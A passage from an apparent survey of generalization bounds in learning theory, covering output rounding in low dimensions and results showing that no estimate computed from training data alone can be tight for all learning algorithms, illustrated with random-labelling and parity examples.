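| Sefidgaran and colleagues: no reliable identification | Gap, or population risk under the linear loss, close to the original | May lie far outside the ball | Any |

The condition on dimension also matters, because when d is small, a learner can round its output to a fine grid and lose little accuracy. In 10 dimensions, rounding that changes a 1-Lipschitz loss by at most 0.01 needs at most about 77 bits per output, whatever the sample size. Yueksel uses this argument to show that order n bits of loss-difference information are unavoidable only if d is at least of order n/log n.

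### Estimating the gap from training data

Many of the tighter bounds use the data distribution or examples not used for training. An estimate computed from only the training set S and the output W would be more convenient, but *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no such estimate can be tight for all algorithms and distributions when the class of models is rich compared with the sample.

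Two learners can have very different population risks even when the pair (S, W) has the same distribution for both. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs and the true labelling is random. Both learners see 1,000 labelled examples. The first keeps the training labels and guesses the rest at random, so its population risk is about 1/2. The second has a built-in preference for a labelling that happens to be the true one and always outputs it, so its population risk is 0. In both cases, W is a random labelling and S is a sample that agrees with it, so (S, W) has the same distribution. Any estimate based on S and W must therefore miss the population risk by about 0.25 on average for at least one of the learners.

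Knowing the algorithm removes this ambiguity, but not all ambiguity. Suppose the true label of a bit string is the parity of a hidden subset of its bits, and the training set is consistent with exactly two subsets. The algorithm picks one of them at random. If it picks correctly, its population risk is 0. Otherwise the risk is 1/2, because two different parities disagree on half of all strings. Nothing in the training data or the code distinguishes the two cases. Gastpar and colleagues prove a general trade-off in which, for rich classes, an algorithm that performs well on certain distributions cannot have an estimate that is tight on all of them.

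*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), by the same group, relates the existence of tight estimates to how much the algorithm's loss varies once the training data are known. In the parity example, the population risk still has a standard deviation of 1/4. An algorithm has a tight estimate if its loss is sufficiently stable, but some unstable algorithms have none. The sample mean in the ridge problem is stable, and its training risk is close to its population risk when n is large, although its CMI bound is vacuous.
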